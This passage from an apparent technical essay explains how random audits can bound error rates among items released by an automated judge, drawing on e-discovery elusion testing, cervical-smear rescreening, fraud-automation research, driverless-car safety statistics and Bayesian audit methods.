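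One such test led to a dispute in Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent case about fans worn around the neck. Favro ruled on it in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) as special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle the companies' disputes over evidence. Deal Genius had searched five people's email and handed over 54 documents. It then read 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

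O2COOL asked for another search of the null set, using words for the product and two men's names. That search returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. O2COOL then proposed a broader search, which returned 18 new documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails, but Deal Genius refused to read them.

Favro ordered Deal Genius to read all 50 documents and hand over any that were relevant. The null set had grown to 662,502 documents by then, and he estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. He thought searching the whole null set for so few would be disproportionate, but reading 50 documents would be no burden. Another reason, he said, was that the 28 documents raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test.

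The 28 documents are weak evidence against the test. A random sample of 2,397 from 590,706 would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. For two relevant documents in 2,397, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.26% at 95% confidence, or about 1,550 documents in the original null set, so finding another 28 is not surprising. The sample supports no claim about the roughly 72,000 documents added to the null set later, because they could not have been selected.

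Favro's complaint about the size of the null set is stronger. Deal Genius had exported the entire mailboxes of two people, although the court had asked for only about four years of email. For a given sample result, the bound on the number of missed documents is proportional to the size of the null set, so hundreds of thousands of emails from the wrong years made the bound much looser. The law firm Sidley summarised the test as "clearly inadequate", but the sample was large enough to bound the rate of missed documents at 0.26%. That rate still allowed for many missed documents because the null set was so large.

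### Why lawyers sample 2,400 documents

According to Favro, elusion samples typically contain between 1,000 and 2,400 documents. Lawyers get these numbers by asking for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The standard formula assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant:

n = 1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.02² = 2,401.

A correction for small collections reduces this to 1,000 when the null set has only about 1,700 documents.

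Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, call the reasoning behind this custom specious. Suppose we estimate that 2% of Canada's 38 million people, or 760,000, believe the earth is flat. With a margin of error of 2 percentage points, that number could be off by as much as the estimate itself. Relevant documents usually make up less than 2% of a null set.

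The sample is more useful for an upper bound than for the estimate it was meant to provide. If all 2,400 documents are irrelevant, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.125%. Grossman and Cormack give 0.15% because they use a two-sided interval. In the running example, an audit of 2,400 items could find at most six errors and still support the 0.5% target, while an audit of 1,000 could find at most one. The customary sizes are reasonable for a 0.5% target, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

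### How a low elusion rate can hide poor recall

Lawyers usually want to know *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Elusion is a poor guide to recall when relevant documents are rare. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant and a review that labels every document irrelevant. The elusion rate is only 1%, but recall is zero. Favro mentions that the parties may agree to stop searching if elusion is below a benchmark such as 2%, which this review would meet.

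Lilith Bat-Leah, an e-discovery specialist, gives a less extreme example in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* (technology-assisted review, which uses a classifier to select documents). A classifier sets aside 100,000 of 150,000 documents, and lawyers find 5 relevant ones in a random sample of 383. The 95% interval for the number of relevant documents missed is about 400 to 3,000. Recall is then between 91% and 99% if the lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they had found only 4,000.

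The Deal Genius figures show the same problem. Two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 suggest that the original null set contained about 490. If only the 54 documents from the disputed search count as found, recall is about 10%. But Deal Genius had also produced well over 2,000 documents late, after earlier complaints about its searches. If 2,000 relevant documents count as found, recall is about 80%. The elusion rate is 0.08% in both calculations.

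Bat-Leah's reply to this criticism is to derive the elusion sample from a recall target. With 4,000 relevant documents found and a target of 75%, the search may have missed at most

4,000 / 0.75 − 4,000 = 1,333

documents, or 1.33% of the 100,000 that nobody read. Bat-Leah expects an elusion rate of 0.65% and calculates that 1,078 documents are enough if at most seven are relevant. That calculation uses a two-sided Wilson interval. With the exact one-sided bound, about 980 documents would do. If the sample of 1,078 contains three relevant documents, the number missed is between 60 and 810, and recall is between 83% and 99%.

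This solves the problem only if the 4,000 found documents really are relevant. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend having one expert judge both sides of the comparison by the same standard. Their protocol, adapted from a 2018 court order in a price-fixing case about chicken, has these steps:

1. Draw 400 documents at random from those that reviewers marked relevant.
2. Draw 400 from those that reviewers marked irrelevant.
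3. Draw 1,600 from those that the classifier excluded.
4. Shuffle all 2,400 together and have an expert judge them without knowing which group each came from.
5. Scale up the relevant documents in each group to the size of that group, and compute recall from the totals.

They chose a total of 2,400 because lawyers already accept that number, "albeit for the wrong reasons".

Even this protocol can overstate recall. Suppose we estimate from samples that reviewers found 7,500 relevant documents and wrongly rejected 800, and a sample of 1,600 from the 500,000 excluded documents contains no relevant ones. The formula counts zero relevant documents in the excluded group and gives a recall of 90%. But finding none in 1,600 only puts an upper bound of 0.19% on the share that is relevant, so the excluded group could contain 935 relevant documents, which would lower recall to 81%. Grossman and Cormack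 say that recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but that the parties should also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what others contain.

### Rescreening cervical smears

In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist examines cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. A senior colleague confirms abnormal findings, but most negative slides get no second look. The negative slides raise the same problem as a model's accepted pool, although the first reader is a person.

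US federal rules (eCFR) require a laboratory to rescreen at least 10% of the cases its staff read as negative. A qualified supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist does this before the laboratory reports the results. The selection must include random cases and cases from patients at above-average risk of cervical cancer. If a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precursor, the laboratory must also recheck any of the patient's negative slides still available from the previous five years. Every year it must count the negative cases that rescreening reclassified as abnormal.

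A 10% sample leaves nine in ten missed cases unexamined. Like any fixed-percentage audit, it bounds the number of errors rather than the error rate. If the rescreeners find no missed cases in the sample and overlook none, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it wrongly reported at most 28 slides as negative, whether it read 1,000 slides or 100,000.

This calculation also requires a random sample, and the rule mixes random and high-risk cases. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, reports that the college's inspection checklist now directs laboratories to include cases that tested positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Rereading these cases is a sensible way to find more mistakes, but the combined error rate no longer describes negative slides in general. For a valid bound, a laboratory would have to analyze the random cases separately or weight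 each group by its size.

### How many missed cases rescreening finds

Tavares (2007), in *Efficiency of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared three kinds of check in Brazil. Random review of 10% of negative smears found 7 more abnormal ones. Review of smears from patients with clinical risk factors found 32. *Rapid prescreening*, in which someone looks briefly at every slide before the full reading, found 132. A companion paper by Tavares, de Sousa and colleagues (2008), *Rapid pre-screening of cervical smears as a method of internal quality control*, gives the sample size as 6,135 smears.

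Tavares concluded that 10% review, the most common method, does not effectively reduce missed cases. This is true, but largely because the reviewers saw so few slides. A perfect review of a random tenth would be expected to find about 13 of the 132, and this one found 7. Still, 7 errors in at most 613 slides puts the upper bound on the error rate at 2.1% or more, which is far from reassuring. Random review can therefore show that a laboratory misses too much, even if the review corrects few of the mistakes.

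The rescreeners' own mistakes are a more serious problem. *100% rapid rescreening for quality assurance in a quality control program* compared full review of a random tenth of 2,568 negative smears from a São Paulo laboratory with a quick look at all of them. The full review found no abnormal smears, while the quick look led to 34 abnormal diagnoses, most of them minor. There is only about a 3% chance that a random tenth would include none of those 34, so the rescreeners probably overlooked some. Finding no abnormal smears in a sample of this size would normally rule out 29 or more missed cases, but there were at least 34.

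*The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) set out to measure how often rescreeners repeat the first reader's mistake. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), the study found that rescreening caught only 30% of missed cases when any atypical cells counted as abnormal, and none when only more serious changes counted. At 30% sensitivity, the São Paulo rescreeners would have found nothing about 35% of the time, so their clean result would not have been surprising. A 10% review that found no errors would then be consistent with up to 98 missed cases instead of 28. An audit meant to show an error rate below 0.5% by finding no errors would need 1,996 slides, and at zero sensitivity no sample would be large enough.

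Most US laboratories that used rescreening reported catching well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies found a figure of around 80%. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger explain that ordinary rescreening has no controls. The sample contains only slides that the first reader called negative, so the results don't show how many abnormalities the second reader would recognise.

Rapid prescreening provides the missing controls. At McGill University's hospital laboratory in Montreal, staff spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears before a different person gave it a full reading without knowing the first result. The laboratory could then count how many of the abnormal smears found by the full reading had been missed by the quick look, and correct its estimate for those misses, much as an owner divides an observed error rate by auditor sensitivity. By the corrected estimate, the full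 reading caught 85% of abnormal smears in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual staff ranged from 64% to 100%.

Britain chose to recheck every negative cervical slide quickly instead of rechecking a tenth of them carefully. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, reports that all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones used this method in 1999. At least two laboratories in Wales mixed known positive slides in with the negatives to test the checkers.

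### Slides and X-rays released by a machine

Automated screening devices make cytology more like the judge pipeline, because some of them remove a share of the slides from the human workload. The US 10% rule, as worded, covers cases that qualified people read as negative. Under the eCFR, laboratories that use automated devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable requirements, but the paragraph on these devices sets no sample size for auditing the slides they release.

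Software that releases chest X-rays as normal would need the same kind of audit. Its sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays it holds back for a radiologist, cannot replace that audit, because the error rate among the released X-rays also depends on how many normal ones it releases.

Even a perfect test result may not show that the error rate among released images meets a target. If the software holds back all of 1,000 abnormal X-rays in a trial, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.3%. At that rate, it would release 9 of a hospital's 3,000 abnormal X-rays. If it also released 1,400 normal ones, those 9 would be 0.64% of the released images, above a 0.5% target. To certify the released images directly, radiologists would have to audit a random sample of them, as in the running example.

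### Approving transactions with old evidence

Fraud departments face a further problem because correct labels arrive late. A customer may dispute a payment weeks after the bank approved it, so today's decisions rest on audits of earlier transactions. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when such audits justify automatic decisions. In Deng's setting, a model gives each transaction a fraud score. The system approves transactions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. It also selects a fixed share of transactions at random for audit, and their labels arrive after a delay.

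Deng first proves that old audits alone cannot bound the current error rate, because past audits and current scores would look the same whether the newly approved transactions were all legitimate or all fraudulent. The argument has the same structure as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof about unlabelled items. A random draw solves the problem in a fixed pool, but here the bank has to act before anyone can know the labels of the new transactions.

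The proof allows for the most extreme change imaginable. A useful guarantee has to assume something milder, and Deng assumes a limit L on how much the error rate can rise per period. If the audit labels are on average g periods old, the current error rate can exceed the audited one by at most L · g. The system may automate a decision only if

upper bound from the audits + L · g ≤ the permitted error rate.

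For a zero-error audit, the allowance for age simply lowers the target:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − (t − L · g)).

In the running example, suppose the owner wants to extend the 0.5% claim to new items, and the error rate could rise by up to 0.05 percentage points a month.

| Average age of the audit labels | Allowance for age | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0% | 598 |
| 2 months | 0.1% | 748 |
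| 4 months | 0.2% | 998 |
| 6 months | 0.3% | 1,497 |
| 8 months | 0.4% | 2,995 |
| 10 months | 0.5% | No number is enough |

The original claim about a fixed pool of 80,000 items needs no such allowance, because the audited items come from that pool and its verdicts don't change.

Combining several months of audits gives a larger sample but an older one. Suppose experts audit 200 items a month, find no errors, and get each label a month late. With the same allowance, three months of audits give a total bound of 0.60%, which is too high. Eight months give 0.41%, the lowest possible. Sixteen months give 0.52%, because the extra age raises the bound more than the extra items lower it. The owner has to choose the number of months before seeing the errors, because searching for a favourable window can produce false certificates, just as searching for a favourable threshold can.

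Deng's method also divides the permitted failure probability among all the thresholds, the two automatic actions and all future periods, with smaller shares for later periods. With 40 candidate thresholds, an overall failure probability of 5% and an error limit of 2%, automatic approval in the first period needs 390 clean audits per threshold, compared with 149 for a single test. By the hundredth period, it needs 846 per threshold.

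### Results on three fraud datasets

Deng tested the method on online payments (IEEE-CIS), two days of European card transactions (ULB-Worldline) and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). The error limits for approvals were 2%, 0.1% and 2%. All three tests used past data in time order, with simulated audits and label delays. If the error rate could not rise at all, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Share audited at random | Decisions automated | Total review workload | Fraud among automatic approvals |
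|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| ULB-Worldline | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Elliptic++ | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

Automation and workload add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated decisions. For the online payments, they review the 15.6% that the system doesn't automate and audit a tenth of the remaining 84.4%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of no drift. The next table shows the share of decisions automated when the error rate may rise by a given fraction of its limit each period. A period is a day for IEEE-CIS, an hour for ULB-Worldline and one of the dataset's time steps for Elliptic++, so the columns are not directly comparable.

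| Permitted rise per period, as a share of the limit | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On one day, the online payments system had 6,643 audits with 85 errors, and the labels were on average 15 days old. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 transactions automatically. Allowing for the error rate to rise by 0.01 percentage points a day would have raised the bound to 2.06%, and the system would have had to choose a stricter threshold or send everything to analysts. The actual fraud rate among the approved transactions was 1.48%.

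On a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications, the system still automated 99.2% of decisions when the permitted rise was 10% of the limit per month, although Deng had predicted that automation would stop at that level. How strict a permitted rise is therefore depends on how far the audit bound already is below the limit.

The method's weak point is the choice of the allowance, L. Deng tried to estimate it from each dataset's history, but the audits were so sparse that the typical upper limits on past changes were 8 to 16 times the permitted error rate. Using those limits would rule out all automation, so the bank has to choose L by judgement and defend that choice. In simulations where the true error rate was just above the permitted rate, the method wrongly allowed automation in up to 4% of cases with the correct allowance, up to 61% with half the correct allowance and nearly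 all cases with none. Setting the allowance 50% too high almost eliminated these mistakes, but the method then allowed safe automation only 1.2% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the correct allowance.

### Custom, regulation and calculation

| Field | Audit size | Source of the number | What a clean audit supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,000 to 2,400 documents | Custom, from a formula for shares near one half | At most 0.30% to 0.125% of the null set is relevant |
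| Medicine | At least 10% of negative smears | Federal regulation | At most 28 missed cases if the sample is random and rescreeners overlook nothing, or 98 if they recognise 30% |
| Finance (Deng's method) | Depends on the error limit, the number of thresholds and the age of the labels | Calculation | The current error rate is within the limit if L is large enough |

All three fields use random selection to get labels that the first stage would not produce. Lawyers and laboratories also search where they expect mistakes. Lawyers run new keywords on the null set, and laboratories take a second look at high-risk patients. In the Deal Genius case, a targeted search found 28 relevant documents and the random sample found two, but only the random sample could be used to estimate how many remained.

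Neither the legal custom nor the medical rule starts from an error rate to rule out. This is less of a problem in medicine, because the second reading can also correct a result before the patient receives it.

Deng calculates whether a given set of audits is sufficient, but does not derive the best share of transactions to audit. In separate runs on the online payments, with labels arriving three days late, auditing 5% of transactions gave a total review workload of 27.0%. Auditing 10% reduced it to 23.2%, because the additional evidence allowed more automation. Auditing 20% and 30% raised it to 29.5% and 37.6% respectively, because the audits took more analyst time than the extra automation saved.

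## What if the target is too low for a random audit?

A random audit usually costs more than the owner can afford when the target is one error in 100,000 items or lower. No other audit can do much better unless the owner assumes something about where the errors are. The owner can make such an assumption, add other evidence, or change either what the pipeline accepts or what they claim about it.

The table gives the size and cost of zero-error audits at 95% confidence, assuming an expert spends two minutes on each item and earns $50 an hour.

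| Target | Clean items needed | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 20 hours | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 hours | $500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 100,000 hours | $5 million |

One expert working 1,800 hours a year would need about five and a half years to audit enough items for a target of one error in 100,000, and 55 years for one in a million. A pool with half the target error rate would still pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to four errors would let a pool with a fifth of the target rate pass 96% of the time, but the audit would then need about 915,000 items for a target of one in 100,000.

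The pool in the running example is too small for such targets. One in 100,000 of 80,000 items is less than one item, so the owner would be claiming that no item is wrong, and supporting that claim takes an audit of 76,000 items. Very low targets make sense for larger pools, or for claims about a judge's error rate on an endless supply of items. In a pool of 10 million, one in 100,000 is 100 wrong items, and auditing about 295,000 items without finding an error is enough to rule out that many.

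### Can a cleverer audit avoid this?

The minimum that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved for any valid audit is (1 − β − δ) · N/m items on average, where m is the number of errors to rule out in a pool of N and β is the chance of failing a pool with no errors. If β and δ are both 5%, this is 90,000 items for the pool of 10 million at one in 100,000, and 900,000 at one in a million. The proof compares two pools:

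1. Auditors examine a pool with no errors. They may choose each item in light of the labels so far and stop when they like. Call the number of items they check T.
2. Now pick m items in the pool at random and make them wrong, without telling the auditors.
3. Until the auditors check one of these m items, they see the same labels as before, so they make the same choices. If they never check one, they reach the same verdict.
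4. Each item they check has a chance of m/N of being one of the m, so the chance that they find any is at most m · T/N.
5. They pass the clean pool with probability at least 1 − β, so they pass the altered pool with probability at least 1 − β − m · E[T]/N, where E[T] is the average of T. A valid audit passes the altered pool with probability at most δ. Rearranging gives the minimum.

The minimum is less than a third of the size of the ordinary zero-error audit, but a cleverer audit can't save that much. Step 4 overstates the auditors' chance of finding an error, because it adds up chances that overlap. The chance that they miss all m items is about e^(−m · T/N), and using this instead raises the minimum to

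(1 − β) · ln((1 − β)/δ) · N/m,

or about 2.8 · N/m. The zero-error audit needs 3.0 · N/m, so the best possible audit saves about 7%.

The proof assumes that the owner fixes the pipeline and the audit rule in advance, that auditors label every item correctly, and that the audit is valid wherever the errors are. The result still holds if the owner can see the judge's confidence scores or every label on the escalated items, because the hidden errors don't affect them. An owner who wants a much smaller audit therefore has to drop the last assumption and assume, without checking, that some patterns of errors don't occur.

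### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers met the same limit when they tried to show that software was safe enough to fly an aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

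They also examined reliability growth models, which fit a trend to a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix its bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The model predicts how further fixes would lower the failure rate, but testers still have to find the bugs.

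Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure there is an even chance that the software will fail within the next t hours. Likewise, if all error rates were equally plausible before an audit, then after n clean items the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over half. An owner who wants even odds that a judge's next million accepted verdicts are all correct would first need to audit a million and find no errors.

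Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-error formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

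Driverless cars have since covered about that distance, with Waymo reporting more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. A newspaper report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit him. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one too. With one death instead of none, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

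The miles also came from successive versions of the software, mostly while the cars were carrying passengers. The evidence needed to justify the release was therefore available only afterward. A pipeline owner who collects audits over several years is in a similar position.

More common outcomes take far fewer miles to test. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches that rate with under 4 million injury-free miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas and found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

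### Adding prior beliefs to a clean audit

A Bayesian analysis lets the owner count evidence from outside the audit. The usual prior for an error rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts like an earlier sample with a errors and b correct items. After n audited items with no errors, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n).

Suppose the target is one in 100,000 and the owner has 100 hours of expert time, enough to audit 3,000 items. If a is 1 and all 3,000 items are clean, the error rate has a 95% probability of being below the target only if b is at least 296,572. That prior is equivalent to almost 300,000 clean items that nobody checked. With it, the owner was already 94.8% sure that the pool met the target before the audit, which raised that figure only to 95%.

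Littlewood and Strigini found the same for software: if testing is short compared with the required time between failures, the observer must in effect believe the conclusion before testing starts. They considered a development method's record as one source of that belief. If the method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To be 94.8% sure of a new pipeline by this formula, the owner would need 18 similar pipelines that all met the target, and it would take 300,000 clean items to show that any one of them did.

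An owner might try to avoid this problem with a prior that claims to express no opinion. Winkler and colleagues warn that such priors disagree when a sample contains no errors, and at low targets the disagreement is enormous:

| Prior | 95% upper figure after 3,000 clean items |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1 in 1,000 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 1 in 1,560 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 1.1 in a million |

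All three priors are symmetric, so each gives a 50% chance that more than half of the pool is wrong, which no owner believes. As *a* shrinks, the prior puts more of its weight near 0 and 100%. A clean audit rules out the rates near 100% and leaves the weight near zero, so under the third prior, an audit a hundredth of the usual size appears to meet a target of one in 100,000. That small size comes almost entirely from the shape of the prior. A prior based on knowledge of the pool avoids this problem, but at this target the knowledge would have to be as strong as in the previous example.

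*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the owner for one belief instead of a whole distribution. The owner might be 90% sure, from earlier evidence, that the error rate is at most one in a million. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. It places the 90% at exactly one in a million, where a good pool is least likely to produce a clean audit, and the other 10% just above the target, where a bad pool is most likely to. With prior confidence θ in a rate of at most ε, the probability that the pool meets the target t after n clean items is at least

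θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n].

With 3,000 clean items, the owner's confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000 rises from 90% to 90.2%. Reaching 95% takes about 83,000 clean items, far fewer than 300,000 but still 2,800 hours of work. The method removes the arbitrary choice of a prior's shape, but it can't be used to tell whether the owner is too confident. If the true rate is at the target, an audit of 83,000 items will find no errors 44% of the time, compared with 5% for an audit of 300,000.

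### Letting scores guide the audit

The judge's confidence scores suggest where errors are likely, so experts could check those items more often. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed such a method, ATLAS, for wildlife records that determine payments to landowners in Kenya. It groups records by species label and camera station and works in a loop:

1. A model predicts the share of wrong labels in each group from the audits so far.
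2. The auditor draws the next record more often from groups that are large and uncertain, but every group with records left keeps some chance.
3. An expert checks the record. The difference between the result and the prediction, divided by the record's chance of selection, corrects the overall estimate.

Dividing by the chance of selection gives more weight to errors in rarely checked groups, so bad predictions make the audit longer but don't bias the estimate. The interval also stays valid whenever the auditor stops. On 33,403 labels, ATLAS typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows stopping at any time.

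In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use language-model judges' verdicts to choose which items people should label. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Their method assumes that items arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, and that every item has at least a fixed minimum chance of review. If the source changes, the interval may not describe the current items, and errors among items with no chance of review go undetected.

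These savings don't carry over to rare errors. A margin of 2 percentage points is four times the 0.5% target and 2,000 times a target of one in 100,000. ATLAS is valid no matter which items contain the errors, so the minimum audit size applies to it too.

Suppose experts audit 598 items from the pool of 80,000 but draw 538 of them from the 10% with the lowest confidence. If the pool contains 400 errors and all are in that 10%, the experts are almost certain to find some. If all 400 are in the other 90%, there is a 72% chance that the 60 items drawn from there contain no errors. A valid bound has to allow for the second case, which makes it looser than the bound from a simple random audit.

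An owner can save work by assuming that the second case doesn't happen. Suppose the error rate in the confident nine tenths is at most a tenth of the rate in the doubtful tenth. The pool's error rate is then at most

0.1 · r + 0.9 · 0.1 · r = 0.19 · r,

where r is the rate in the doubtful tenth. For a pool target of one in 100,000, r only has to be below about one in 19,000, which takes about 57,000 clean items, all from the doubtful tenth. If the assumption is false and both parts have the same error rate, a pool at the target passes this audit 57% of the time. The owner can't check the assumption cheaply, because that would mean measuring the very low error rate among the confident items. The assumption would fail for a judge like JEV on free-form answers, where its confidence was uninformative.

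Lin and colleagues also offer a version for cases where the guarantee needs too many audits, which relies instead on a Bayesian model of how labels get confused. This can reduce the number of audits further, but if the model is wrong, the interval can miss the true rate more often than stated.

### Extrapolating from milder failures

Serious errors are often too rare to count even when minor ones are common enough to measure. The owner can still bound the rate of serious errors by multiplying a bound on the rate of all errors by a bound on the share that are serious. Suppose an audit of 7,376 accepted items finds no errors of any kind, so the error rate is below 0.05% at 97.5% confidence. Reviewers have already found thousands of wrong verdicts among the escalated items, and a random sample of 183 of these contains no serious errors. At most 2% of errors on escalated items are therefore serious,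 also at 97.5% confidence. If that limit also holds for errors on accepted items, fewer than one in 100,000 accepted items are seriously wrong, with joint confidence of 95%. The audit takes about 250 hours, compared with 10,000 for auditing serious errors directly.

This calculation assumes that errors the judge made with high confidence are no more likely to be serious than those it made with low confidence. If 20% of the errors in the pool are serious, the rate of serious errors could be one in 10,000, ten times the claimed rate. Using driverless cars' injury record to predict deaths would require the same kind of assumption. Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers show about 71 reported injuries for every death, but a driverless car may avoid ordinary collisions and still fail in an unusual way that is more often fatal.

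Language models allow another kind of extrapolation, because they assign a probability to each possible output. A tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer to a prompt without waiting for the model to produce it. The tester can do this for a few thousand prompts, measure how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts, and extend that trend to estimate the highest probability among the millions of prompts that users will send.

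The trend is useful only if the unseen prompts follow the same pattern as the seen ones. A rare kind of prompt that triggers a different failure would break the pattern, and the sample would contain no sign of it. Extrapolation has a further problem for judges, because the model's probability measures how likely it is to give a verdict rather than how likely that verdict is to be right. JEV gave some verdicts a probability of 1, and the benchmarks counted about 2% of those as wrong. Extrapolating from JEV's probabilities would have predicted almost no errors among them.

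### What the owner can change instead

Accepting fewer items reduces the audit but usually increases the total work. Suppose a dataset has 10 million items and the owner wants fewer than 100 unreviewed errors. If the judge accepts 8 million, experts must audit about 236,000 of them and reviewers must check the other 2 million. If it accepts only 1 million, the audit shrinks to about 30,000 items, but reviewers must check 9 million. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore have the owner pick, from the acceptance rules whose certified bound meets the target, the one that sends the fewest items to reviewers.

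It makes more sense to remove only the items where an error would be very costly. If 2,000 of the 80,000 accepted items are large invoices, reviewers can check all 2,000 in 67 hours. The owner can then keep the 0.5% target for the other 78,000.

The cost of finding an error gives a rough guide to how low a target should be. At $50 an hour and two minutes per item, each review costs $1.67. Finding an error therefore costs about $333 if one item in 200 is wrong, and about $167,000 if one in 100,000 is. Further checking at the lower error rate is worthwhile only if a typical error does at least $167,000 of damage, so a very low target should apply only to errors that harmful.

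The owner can also measure harm instead of counting errors. In the Kenyan records, mislabelling cattle as lions would add a rare species and could raise a landowner's payment, while confusing two common, closely related species would change little. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, compared with 4.94 after experts corrected them. For invoices, the harm may depend on the amount. If experts draw invoices with probability proportional to their recorded value, 598 draws with no errors show with 95% confidence that wrong invoices account for less than 0.5% of the total recorded value. Financial auditors call this *monetary-unit sampling*. It is poor at finding invoices recorded far below their true amount, because an invoice for $1 million recorded as $1,000 has little chance of being drawn.

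Lowering the confidence level reduces the number of items to audit by less than an owner might hope. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, a target of one error in 100,000 still requires auditing 69,315 items and finding no errors, and a pool with an error rate exactly at the target passes half the time.

Making a weaker claim about the error rate saves much more auditing. If 2,995 audited items are all correct, the owner can say that fewer than 0.1% of the accepted items are wrong. If a customer also needs a figure for serious errors, the owner can give it separately and state the assumption behind it, such as "at most 2% of errors are serious". The customer can then judge that assumption, which the audit did not test.
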